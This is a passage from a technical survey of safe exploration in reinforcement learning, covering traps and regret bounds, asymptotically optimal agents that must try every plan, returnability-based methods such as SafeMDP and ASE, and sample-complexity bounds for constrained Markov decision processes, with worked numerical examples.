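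Adding a ladder from the pit back to the start would make the environment communicating. If the climb takes 20 steps, a learner that falls once loses about 10 units of the reward it could have earned by staying. The reward lost to a mistake would then depend on the environment's diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the quickest route. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the worst-case regret of any algorithm over T steps is at least of the order of √(SAdT), where d is the diameter. Replacing the 20-step ladder with a 2,000-step one would multiply d by about 100 and this lower bound by about 10.

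Without some such condition, researchers cannot prove useful regret bounds. *REGAL* (2012) explains that this is because the learner may be in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. The paper therefore assumes that the environment is "weakly communicating", which means that its states divide into two sets. The learner can travel between any two states in one set, and it eventually leaves the other for good, whatever it does.

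Even this condition permits a trap if no policy can avoid it forever. Suppose the ledge is crumbling, so each time the learner stays, it has a 1% chance of falling into the pit. Every policy now ends in the pit, and the environment is weakly communicating. Staying is still worth 4.6 at the start, compared with 0 in the pit, so an early fall is a loss. But Osband and Van Roy measure regret against the best long-run average reward, which is 0 here, so a learner that jumps immediately has no regret. Real machines are in a similar situation. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that there is almost always a very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system.

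The communicating assumption is a form of prior knowledge. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats the class of environments an algorithm is designed for as the learner's assumptions about its hidden environment. Someone who deploys a learner with such a guarantee is in effect asserting that none of its available actions is irreversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that errors in this assumption are unusually harmful. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one designed on the assumption that every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically, because it makes no attempt to avoid irreversible ones.

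The PAC-MDP theorem does not need the assumption. Strehl and colleagues present this as an advantage, since their bounds do not contain a diameter, which may be hard to determine in advance. Moldovan and Abbeel write that efficient exploration guarantees "cease to hold" in environments that are not ergodic. That is true of regret bounds that rely on the condition. Under Kakade's definition, however, R-MAX's guarantee holds in the pit environment exactly as stated, but it no longer implies that the learner does well. The bound needs no diameter because it compares the learner only with what is still possible from its current state.

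A communicating environment can also be dangerous, because an unsafe state, such as one where the learner hits a bystander, need not be a trap. Assuming that the learner can always recover does not protect anyone else. In simulations covered in the next section, R-MAX and MBIE repeatedly entered unsafe states.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues extend the argument beyond finite Markov decision processes. They cover every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including those that change over time, never repeat a state or reveal only part of what is happening. The agent is never reset. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the difference between the optimal value and its own value goes to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average difference over time goes to zero. Both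 definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally".

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that the maximum is 1. Their theorem requires one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it must not come to expect near-maximal rewards for most of the future that counts toward its value.

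Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or permanently lose access to it. An event remains accessible if the agent infinitely often encounters a recognisable situation in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it permanently loses access to that event. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem allows the event to remain accessible in situations that become increasingly rare.

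The proof again uses a twin environment. Suppose an agent tries some plan only five times, even though it keeps getting the chance. The twin is another computable environment that behaves identically until the sixth try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the twin, it repeatedly passes up a value of 1 while its own value stays below that, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often. If one of these plans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent on each try, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

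This proof needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already expects the maximum has nothing better to look for. The assumption matters less than it seems, since the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review try everything whether or not it holds.

The argument does not carry over directly to PAC-MDP learners. In a finite process with fixed probabilities, R-MAX can stop collecting data on an action after m tries. With m = 10 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction per try, it would survive all ten tries about 99% of the time. The argument needs endless repetition only because the general environments can change at any time. Cohen and colleagues chose this setting because they consider it closer to the real world, but the theorem does not cover an agent that can rule out such changes in advance.

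The word "incapacitated" is also open to objection. A robot kept from a cliff by a strong fence may permanently lose the ability to destroy itself and still do useful work. Under the theorem, it would count as incapacitated, just like a robot that has lost its wheels. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. They defend it for advanced agents in the real world, arguing that an agent unable to reach any destructive state would have lost much of its ordinary ability, but this is an empirical claim that the theorem does not prove.

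They also leave "destruction" undefined. An obvious definition, such as receiving no reward ever again, would count an agent as destroyed even if it had arranged for a copy of itself to continue on another machine. The theorem does not depend on the choice of definition because it covers every event. But that also makes it less specifically a result about danger, since it applies equally to the event that the agent cures a disease. It also gives no timescale, so an agent might complete its useful life long before the event occurs.

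Perhaps the most important objection is that nobody should want asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues largely agree. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it and so accepted that he might be missing a great opportunity. They point out that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

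A simplified example illustrates this. An agent can take a reward of 0.5 at every step or try a second action, which may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time but has a 50% chance of never doing so. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled to a maximum of 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that it will ever give one falls to at most 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

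Such an agent can refuse a jump forever, but whether it does depends on its prior. The same calculation that leads it to stop after step 100 also leads it to explore at the beginning, when it knows least about what the action might do. In a forum post about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen called the result "nothing too surprising" and concluded that a person or some other trusted entity should do the exploring instead.

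## Learning from an initial safe set

A learner can avoid traps while it explores if its designer tells it where it can safely start and gives it a way to judge actions before trying them. It can then gradually extend the region it knows to be safe, entering new states only after it has established a safe route back. Researchers call the existence of such a route returnability.

### Safety as the ability to return

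Moldovan and Abbeel built their 2012 method on returnability. Their learner starts in a home state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. An operator may recall it at any time, for example because a helicopter is low on fuel. An exploration policy is safe at level q if some return policy would then bring the learner home with probability at least q:

E[Pr(the return policy reaches home from s_T)] ≥ q,

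where s_T is the state in which the recall comes, and the expectation covers both the belief and the chance outcomes along the way. Moldovan and Abbeel write the safety level as δ, although δ usually stands for a probability of failure.

The same return policy has to work across the whole belief. Suppose the way home is either the left path or the right path, with equal probability, and the other path ends in a trap. A safe return exists in both cases, but the learner does not know which path to take, so its chance of getting home is only 50%.

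Planning with average transition probabilities can also make a move look safer than it is. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the learner can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. If it moves east, the way back crosses an unseen square that has a 1/5 chance of being too high to climb. The square's height never changes, so the true chance of return is 80% no matter how many times the learner tries. In the averaged model, each attempt has a separate 80% chance of success, so a learner that keeps trying is certain to return eventually.

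Deciding whether any policy is safe at a given level is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with the averaged model but add a negative correction wherever the learner is unsure of the transition probabilities:

σ(s,a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a))], summed over next states s′.

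Here P is the unknown transition probability and p is its average under the belief. For the climb, σ = −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32. The estimated chance of return v satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives v = 0.6. This estimate is below the true 80%, so the learner may refuse moves that are safe enough, but it never accepts one whose chance of return under its belief is too low.

At each step, the algorithm first finds the best return policy and then the most informative exploration policy that satisfies the condition. Moldovan and Abbeel tested it in a simulation based on elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could not get out of a crater. They measured how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its elevation map over 15,000 steps. With no safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in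 a crater and reduced entropy by only 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. A rover that planned with averages at level 0.98 did as badly as one with no safety condition.

The safety level applies to each plan separately. The rover makes a new plan at every step, so a level of 0.98 does not limit its chance of getting stuck during the whole run to 2%. The guarantee also depends on the belief. If the belief underestimates steep slopes, a plan to descend into a crater can meet the safety level.

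### SafeMDP: a known map with unknown hazards

The SafeMDP algorithm, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, has a safety guarantee that covers the whole run. The learner is told exactly where every action leads but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety value, which the learner can measure with some noise, and is unsafe if that value is below a threshold.

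The algorithm can assess unvisited states because it assumes that safety values change smoothly. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the value changes by at most 2 per metre, and a measured state has, with high confidence, a value of at least 3. Every state within 1.5 metres must then be safe. The confidence limits come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at new points from nearby measurements.

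The learner keeps a set of states it may visit. It adds a state only if the state is safe and the learner can reach it from the current set and return through safe states. It then measures the most uncertain of the states in the set that might allow it to add more.

With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also found every state that it can certify as safe from the initial set with measurements of accuracy ε. The theorem does not cover reward, because the learner's only goal is to explore.

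In a simulation of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, where climbs steeper than 30 degrees were unsafe, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe climb. A version that did not check for a route back got stuck quickly. Another version checked that a route existed on the map but ignored the slopes, so it entered a crater and attempted an unsafe climb.

These results do not test the theorem directly, because the experiment used much narrower confidence intervals. The theorem sets the half-width of each interval at √β standard deviations, where

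β = 2B + 300 × I × ln³(t/δ).

B limits how irregular the safety values can be, I measures how much t observations can reveal, and t is the number of the current measurement. With t = 100, δ = 0.05 and I as low as 1, the half-width is more than 360 standard deviations. The experiment used β = 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is correct, a given state's true value has about an 8% chance of being below its interval. The authors acknowledge that this setting is meant to provide safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run.

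### Adding a reward guarantee: Safe-PAC-MDP

Roderick and colleagues wanted a learner that would also earn nearly as much reward as possible, in environments where outcomes are random and their probabilities unknown. Their learner knows all the rewards in advance, and a negative reward marks a state-action pair as dangerous. An algorithm is Safe-PAC-MDP if, for every ε and δ, the following both hold over the whole infinite run with probability at least 1 − δ:

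- R(s_t, a_t) ≥ 0 at every step t.
- V^L(c_t) < V^safe(s_t) − ε on at most a polynomial number of steps.

V^L is again the value of the learner's behaviour, and V^safe is the value of the safe-optimal policy defined below. The published definition reverses the inequality in the second condition, which would limit the number of good steps instead of the number of mistakes.

Roderick and colleagues define a safe set as a set of state-action pairs that meets two conditions. No pair in the set has a negative reward, and every state that could follow a pair in the set has an action in the set, so the learner never has to leave the set. The learner starts with one such set, Z₀. The larger set Z_safe contains every pair from which some policy is certain to return to Z₀ without a negative reward on the way. The safe-optimal policy is the best policy that uses only pairs in Z_safe.

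Suppose Z₀ contains only the action "stay" in the pit and summit environments of the previous section. Neither the pit nor the summit has a way back, so "jump" is outside Z_safe in both environments, and the safe-optimal policy is to stay. A learner that stays forever therefore makes no counted mistakes, even in the summit environment, where jumping would be worth 9 instead of 5. The guarantee is compatible with safety because it no longer requires the learner to find out where an irreversible action leads.

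R-MAX was more likely to jump when the parameter δ was smaller, because it had to jump to meet its guarantee. In Safe-PAC-MDP, a smaller δ instead makes the learner safer, because δ includes the probability of ever taking a dangerous action.

### Five assumptions

Roderick and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), is Safe-PAC-MDP under five assumptions.

The designer must supply an initial safe set, Z₀, that contains the starting state and allows the learner to travel between any two of its states. Without Z₀, the learner could not know whether its first action was safe. If it could not move freely within Z₀, it might get stuck in part of the set before gathering the data it needed. Z₀ must also be completely safe, which is hard to achieve with a physical machine. In Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation, exploration at a safety level of 1 was impossible.

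**A connected safe region.** The learner must also be able to travel safely between any two states in Z_safe. Every state-action pair in Z_safe has a route back to Z₀ by definition, so this only adds that the learner can get there from Z₀. Otherwise, Z_safe might include a hilltop that the learner could never climb, even though it could walk down from there to its starting point. The proof could not rely on the learner reaching every safe state. This is the mildest of the five assumptions, because states the learner can never reach have no effect on its run.

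ASE assumes that, within any connected safe region, the learner has at least a 50% chance of reaching any chosen state within H_com steps, where H_com is polynomial in S and A. R-MAX does not need this assumption because it learns about an action by taking it, whereas ASE may have to practise a similar action elsewhere and then travel back. If the journey took exponentially long, the learner could make exponentially many mistakes that count towards its sample complexity.

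A walk along a line with equal chances of moving forwards and backwards has polynomial travel time, though Roderick and colleagues use it as an example of exponential travel time. With a wall behind the start, a learner takes 420 steps on average to get 20 squares along the line. The time grows exponentially only if the learner tends to drift backwards. If only one move in three goes forwards, the same journey takes about 6.3 million steps on average, and each additional square roughly doubles the time.

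The designer must know a positive number τ such that every transition probability is either 0 or at least τ. The learner may take an action only if it knows every state that could follow. Without a minimum probability, no finite number of tries could show that a transition was impossible rather than rare.

**Analogies along the way back.** The designer provides a function that matches the outcomes of one state-action pair with those of another, and an upper bound Δ on the total difference between their probabilities. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker with a practice rope a few feet above the ground. If a step has the same effect on both ropes, Δ is 0 and the walker can learn from the low rope what would happen on the high one. Whenever the learner considers a pair in Z_safe just outside its current safe set, there must be a safe route back on which every unfamiliar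 pair has a counterpart in the current set with Δ at most τ/4.

A lack of suitable analogies does not put the learner in danger, but it may keep the safe set from growing and leave the learner with a poor policy forever. Wrong analogies can lead it into danger, and so can setting τ too high. Suppose the designer sets τ = 0.05, but a step on the high rope has a 0.5% chance of a fall that never happens on the practice rope. The outcome probabilities for the two ropes differ by a total of 0.01, within the permitted τ/4 = 0.0125, so the learner can certify the high rope as safe however long it practises.

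### How the algorithm expands its safe set

ASE combines three policies. The goal policy pursues reward optimistically, much as MBIE does. The explore policy gathers data inside the current safe set, and the switch policy returns the learner to the goal policy's route.

In the tightrope example, Z₀ contains the ground and the low practice rope, and the reward is at the far end of the high rope. The goal policy crosses the high rope, which is outside the safe set, so the learner does not follow it yet. The learner first finds where the goal policy leaves the safe set, at the first step onto the high rope. From there, it searches outwards through the states that might follow until it finds actions whose outcomes are still uncertain. The explore policy then practises the matching actions on the low rope, including turning round and walking back.

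After each new piece of data, the algorithm checks whether it can expand the safe set. It begins with all the pairs outside the set that have no negative reward and whose possible next states it has identified, either directly or by analogy. It then removes every pair that

1. the learner cannot reach from the current safe set,
2. has no possible route back to the safe set, or
3. might lead to a state with no action in either the safe set or the remaining list.

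Removing one state-action pair may make others fail the checks, so the algorithm repeats the checks until it has no more pairs to remove. Suppose a step usually takes the walker one metre along the high rope but sometimes two, and the learner does not yet know how to get back from two metres. The algorithm removes the step. If that step was the only way to reach the one-metre position, the next round removes the actions there too.

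The second check requires only that a route back be possible, but together with the third it ensures that the learner eventually returns with probability 1. The learner cannot leave the approved region, and it has some chance of getting back from every state in that region.

Once the safe set contains every state-action pair that the goal policy might visit, the switch policy takes the learner to the high rope and the goal policy takes over. If the search finds nothing useful to practise, the algorithm marks the step as unsafe and computes a new goal policy without it. ASE would rule out jumping this way in the pit and summit environments.

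If the walker ever falls during practice, ASE treats a fall as a possible outcome of the matching step on the high rope. It then never adds that step to the safe set, even if the chance of a fall is small and the reward is large.

### True and false safe islands

The algorithm requires a route back even from a new region that appears harmless, because the region may be a safe island. Roderick and colleagues call an island "true" if it has no safe exit and "false" if it has a safe exit that the learner has not yet shown to be safe.

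A false island threatens the reward guarantee. Suppose a robot enters a small room whose only exit is an unfamiliar ramp. The ramp is safe and leads to a much better part of the building, but nothing in the room resembles it, so the robot cannot learn that the ramp is safe by practising there. The robot therefore stays in the room, and every step counts as a mistake because the safe-optimal policy would leave. ASE avoids the problem by establishing that the ramp is safe before the robot enters the room.

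Roderick and colleagues left true islands out of Z_safe, although entering one would not break the guarantee. To distinguish a true island from a false one, the learner would have to check every possible way out and show that none was safe, which they judged impractical in many settings. Because of this exclusion, an ASE learner would not make a harmless one-way trip to a place where it could collect far more reward.

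### What the guarantee costs

The theorem limits the number of counted mistakes to the order of

H m S A ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where m is the number of visits the algorithm uses for each state-action pair. Ignoring logarithms, H is 1/(1 − γ) or H_com, whichever is larger, and m is about S/ε̃², where ε̃ is the smallest of τ, ε(1 − γ)² and 1/H².

If travel is quick and τ is not too small, the expression reduces to S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), the same rate as for R-MAX in the 2009 analysis. For the 25-square grid with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 2.5 × 10¹². With long travel times, the bound grows as the fifth power of H_com, reaching 2.5 × 10¹⁵ at H_com = 100. Roderick and colleagues say they wanted to show that one algorithm could be both safe and PAC-MDP, and did not aim for a tight bound.

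The data needed to certify a single action are easier to calculate. ASE uses the same error limit as R-MAX, so after n visits to a pair, the confidence interval for its transition probabilities has width

√( 2[ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ_T)] / n ),

where δ_T is the permitted chance of error for that interval. The algorithm can identify a pair's possible next states once the width is at most τ/2. With S = 100, τ = 0.05 and δ_T = 10⁻⁶, the expression in square brackets is about 83.1, so a width of 0.025 takes about 266,000 visits. At one try per second, this is about three days of practice for one action.

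Learning takes longer when the analogy is imperfect, because the difference Δ adds to the width. If Δ = τ/4, the practice pair needs a width of τ/4 as well, which requires about 1.06 million visits, or 12 days.

Most of this effort goes into estimating the probabilities accurately, but the safety check depends only on which outcomes are possible. An outcome with a probability of at least 0.05 has less than a one in a million chance of not appearing in 270 tries. A test that only identifies the possible outcomes could therefore need just a few hundred visits, although the reward guarantee would still require accurate probability estimates.

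### Experiments

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two simulated environments, running five trials of each algorithm. One was a grid world with five islands surrounded by dangerous squares, which the learner had to jump over to reach its goal. The other was a platform game in which a bad jump could make a later fall unavoidable. The analogies matched the same action in nearby squares of the grid or on the same type of surface in the game.

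Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with MBIE, R-MAX and ε-greedy, which usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes chooses at random. All three used the same analogies as ASE to speed up learning, but had no safety restrictions. They also tested three methods with safety restrictions, which were safe versions of R-MAX and ε-greedy and a version of ASE that expanded its safe set in every direction. The table gives the average number of unsafe states each algorithm entered.

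| Algorithm | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the three restricted methods | 0 | 0 |

MBIE entered far fewer unsafe states than R-MAX because it explored mainly in the direction of the goal. It still entered more than 80 in each environment, so efficient exploration reduces accidents without eliminating them. ASE took far fewer suboptimal actions than the other safe methods before it settled on a good policy, which suggests that expanding the safe set only where the goal policy needs it avoids a lot of exploration.

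The absence of unsafe states is encouraging, but five trials cannot establish a low failure rate. An algorithm that failed in 45% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing five runs without a failure. The experiments also used analogies chosen by people who knew how the simulated environments worked, so they do not show how often a designer would choose suitable analogies for a real machine.

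### Continuous states

ASE needs a finite list of states, and Roderick and colleagues left continuous environments to future work. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent algorithms for continuous environments, including its own, SBSRL. These algorithms generally start from a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe states.

ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues published in 2025, first explores while ignoring reward, then switches to earning it. A 2026 algorithm by Wendl, As and colleagues instead adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, and its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. According to Vignola and colleagues, both methods assume an initial model with reliable error limits and a set of policies already known to be safe. They add that ActSafe relies on a worst-case calculation that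 is generally intractable, so in practice it uses approximations that the original guarantee does not cover.

SBSRL replaces the worst case with many randomly drawn models of the environment. Before each episode, it looks for a policy whose expected total harm, such as from collisions, is below a set limit in every model. The policy must also visit states that are uncertain enough to provide useful data. When no safe policy meets this requirement, exploration ends and the algorithm chooses the safe policy with the highest estimated reward.

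The guarantee assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution and that the true dynamics differ from the initial model by a smooth function whose maximum size B is known. It also assumes that at least one policy stays below the budget by some margin in every environment consistent with the initial model. The remaining assumptions ensure that the dynamics are regular enough to learn from a finite amount of data.

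With probability at least 1 − 2δ, SBSRL then keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode and stops after a finite number of episodes. Its final policy is within ε of the best policy that stays slightly below the budget and is connected to the initial safe policies, meaning that one can change gradually into the other without passing through an unsafe policy. The theorem does not guarantee that SBSRL will find a better policy that may exist beyond a gap of unsafe ones, much as ASE is not expected to reach a true safe island.

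The theorem can require an impractical number of models, because at least one must be very close to the true dynamics everywhere. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, there are four state variables, the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the initial safe policy has a margin of 1. The closest model must then be within 0.000005 of the true dynamics.

The number of models also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose B = 2, δ = 0.05, and a random draw has a 5% chance of being close enough to its average in each variable. The formula then requires about 65,400 models for two variables and 1.43 billion for four. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

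In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL kept within its cost limit throughout training, while a version that planned with only the average model exceeded it. Vignola and colleagues also tested the approach on a remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tyres. The car had 45 input variables, so they replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. After training on recorded drives, the system improved on its initial policy in three runs while keeping the cost of collisions within the limit.

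SBSRL works in episodes, so someone has to return the car to its starting position after each one. Vignola and colleagues list this and the use of expected cost as limitations. An expected-cost budget of 1 still allows a policy that has a 1% chance of a crash with a cost of 100.

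## Limits on expected cost: constrained Markov decision processes

Methods based on safe sets rule out every action that might lead to danger. Some tasks leave no useful policy that meets this standard. A delivery robot in a busy building will occasionally scrape a wall, for example. A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer say how much of this is acceptable. Each state-action pair has a cost c(s,a) as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget b:

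maximise V_r^π subject to V_c^π ≤ b,

where V_r^π and V_c^π are the expected total reward and cost of policy π over an episode of H steps. Rewards and costs at each step lie between 0 and 1. If the cost is 1 whenever the learner enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the budget is the expected number of entries per episode.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Suppose each episode is a single trip, and the robot can take a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut gives a reward of 1, but the robot scrapes a wall on half of those trips. The detour gives a reward of 0.5 and never causes a scrape. The budget is 0.1 scrapes per trip.

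Always taking the shortcut has an expected cost of 0.5, which is over the budget, while always taking the detour has no cost but an expected reward of only 0.5. The best policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.2, for an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.6.

A fixed penalty for each scrape cannot produce this behaviour. With a penalty of λ, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.5λ. The robot should always take it if λ is below 1 and never if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, the two routes are equally good, so the robot has no reason to take the shortcut on one trip in five rather than in any other proportion.

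For a known environment, the best policy comes from a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Its unknowns are the state-action frequencies θ_h(s,a), the probability that the learner is in state s and takes action a at step h. The program is

maximise Σ r(s,a) θ_h(s,a), summed over h, s and a, subject to

- Σ c(s,a) θ_h(s,a) ≤ b, with the same sum;
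- Σ θ₁(s,a), summed over a, equals the probability of starting in s;
- Σ θ_{h+1}(s′,a′), summed over a′, equals Σ T(s′|s,a) θ_h(s,a), summed over s and a;
- no θ_h(s,a) is negative.

The third constraint requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there. The policy takes action a in state s at step h with probability θ_h(s,a) divided by the sum of θ_h(s,a′) over all actions a′. For the grid of 25 squares and four actions with H = 10, the program has 1,000 unknowns.

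### Nearly within the budget, or strictly within it

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities can only estimate a policy's cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) distinguishes two guarantees for the policy the learner returns. Both require its reward to be within ε of the reward of the best policy that meets the budget b. Relaxed feasibility allows its cost to be as high as b + ε, while strict feasibility requires the cost to be at most b.

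Their learner uses a simulator (a generative model) to estimate the transition probabilities. In each round, it finds the policy that maximizes reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a penalty weight. This is an ordinary unconstrained problem. The learner then raises λ if the policy's cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise.

In the robot example, the algorithm selects either the shortcut or the detour in each round. The shortcut exceeds the budget by 0.4 and the detour is 0.1 below it, so one round with the shortcut raises the Lagrange multiplier as much as four rounds with the detour lower it. The algorithm therefore selects the shortcut in about one round in five. It returns a mixture that picks one round's policy at random, and this mixture approximates the best policy even though no single round found it.

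With discounting, relaxed feasibility takes about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples, ignoring logarithms. This matches the best rate for a problem without constraints. Strict feasibility takes about

SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁵ζ²),

where ζ is the Slater gap, the margin by which the safest policy stays under the budget. (It has no connection with the ζ in the R-MAX proof.)

The gap matters because a learner with imperfect estimates must aim below the budget to be sure of meeting it. Suppose γ = 0.9, and one policy has the maximum value of 10 and an expected cost of exactly b. The safest policy has a value of 0 and an expected cost of b − 0.1, so ζ = 0.1. To leave a margin of 0.01 for estimation errors, the learner must give the safest policy a weight of 10% in a mixture of the two, which lowers the value by 1. To lose at most 0.1 in value, it must keep the margin to at most 0.001.

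The learner therefore has to estimate costs to within 0.001 instead of 0.1. Making an estimate 100 times more precise takes 10,000 times as many samples. For the grid with ε = 0.1, the rate rises from 10⁷ to 10¹¹. In general, the extra factor is the square of the ratio of the maximum value to ζ, so it falls to 1 only when ζ is as large as the maximum value.

Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound when γ is close enough to 1 and ε and δ are small enough, so no algorithm can avoid the factor in the worst case. The learner does not need to know ζ in advance, because it can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra samples, or 10⁷ for the grid.

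Other versions of the problem have the same difficulty. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) replaces discounted reward with long-run average reward, and its bound for strict feasibility also contains 1/ζ². *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the gap as the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy every constraint, so adding a constraint can shrink the gap but never widen it.

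### Learning without a simulator

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, achieve similar rates for a learner that has to collect its data by acting. The number of episodes, ignoring logarithms, is

SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility, and

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility.

With H = 10 and ζ = 0.1, the grid needs 10⁷ episodes at the relaxed rate and 10¹¹ at the strict rate. The relaxed rate again matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. The strict rate matches the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues after conversion to episodes. Their bound is for learning with a simulator, but it also applies to online learning, which cannot need fewer samples because a simulator can run any online learner.

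The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and known reward and cost functions, although Liu, Li and Yang say that the results extend easily to unknown reward and cost functions. The algorithm also takes ζ as an input. It does not use a known safe policy with a known cost, although their discussion of earlier work refers to one.

One difficulty in the proof is that a policy that is optimal from the start of an episode may not be optimal from later steps. The budget applies to the whole episode, so the right action in one state depends on how much expected cost the policy incurs elsewhere. Subtracting a weighted cost from the reward lets the learner plan backwards from the last step, as in an unconstrained problem. The algorithm updates its model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step doubles, which limits how many models the proof has to cover.

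The algorithm underestimates costs so that it does not reject a good policy for lack of data. Under strict feasibility, it compensates by lowering the budget by ζε/(2H), which is 0.0005 for the grid. At the start, however, its estimated cost is zero for every policy, so the budget does not restrict its behaviour.

"Zero violation" here applies only to the policy the algorithm returns. That policy is a mixture of all the policies used during learning, including the early ones. The mixture's average expected cost is within the budget, but someone who deploys it will sometimes run a policy whose own expected cost is above the budget.

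### How cautious episodes cancel reckless ones

Liu, Li and Yang measure violation during K episodes as

max(0, Σ (V_c^{π_k} − b)), summed over k = 1 to K,

where π_k is the policy in episode k. An episode below the budget therefore offsets one above it. If the robot takes the shortcut on every fifth trip and the detour on the other four, each shortcut adds 0.4 to the sum and the four detours subtract 0.4. The total violation is zero after every cycle in which the detours come first. The regret is also zero over a full cycle, because the robot earns an average of 0.6 per trip. By both measures, this learner is perfect, even though it exceeds the budget on every fifth trip.

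A stricter measure adds up only the excess:

Σ max(0, V_c^{π_k} − b).

Over a million trips, the same robot has an excess of 0.4 in each of 200,000 episodes, for a total of 80,000. According to Liu, Li and Yang, Efroni and colleagues introduced this measure for constrained processes in 2020.

Which measure is better depends on who bears the cost. The robot scrapes a wall about 100,000 times in a million trips, the rate the budget allows. An owner who pays for each repair has no reason to care how the scrapes are spread across trips. But if each episode treated a different patient, a fifth of the patients would face a 50% risk of harm and the rest none.

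The order of the trips matters too. A robot that takes the shortcut for its first 200,000 trips and the detour for the next 800,000 also ends with a summed violation of zero. But if its owner retires it after 500,000 trips, it will have caused about 100,000 scrapes, twice the number permitted for that many trips, with no later detours to offset the excess.

Counting only the excess does not remove every such problem. Suppose the robot tosses a weighted coin before each trip and takes the shortcut with probability 0.2. It takes the shortcut as often as before, but each trip's policy now includes the toss and has an expected cost of exactly 0.1, so the excess is zero. Every patient faces the same 10% risk before the toss, but afterward the risk depends on the result.

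### Uniform-PAC under constraints

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, count episodes instead of adding up violations, so episodes that stay under the budget cannot offset those that exceed it. One count covers episodes whose reward is more than ε below the optimum, and the other covers episodes whose cost is more than ε above the budget. Both counts must meet the uniform-PAC criterion, so larger violations must be rarer and the policies must converge to optimal behaviour within the budget.

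Ordinary methods that adjust a penalty do not converge in this way, because they alternate between extremes like the shortcut and the detour. Kitamura and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the objective, so that the robot's probability of taking the shortcut changes gradually with the penalty instead of jumping between 0 and 1. They also add a term that stabilises the penalty, and shrink both additions over time so that they do not distort the final policy.

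The bound on each count, with one constraint and without logarithms, is

S^3.5 A² H²⁵ / (ε⁷ζ⁷).

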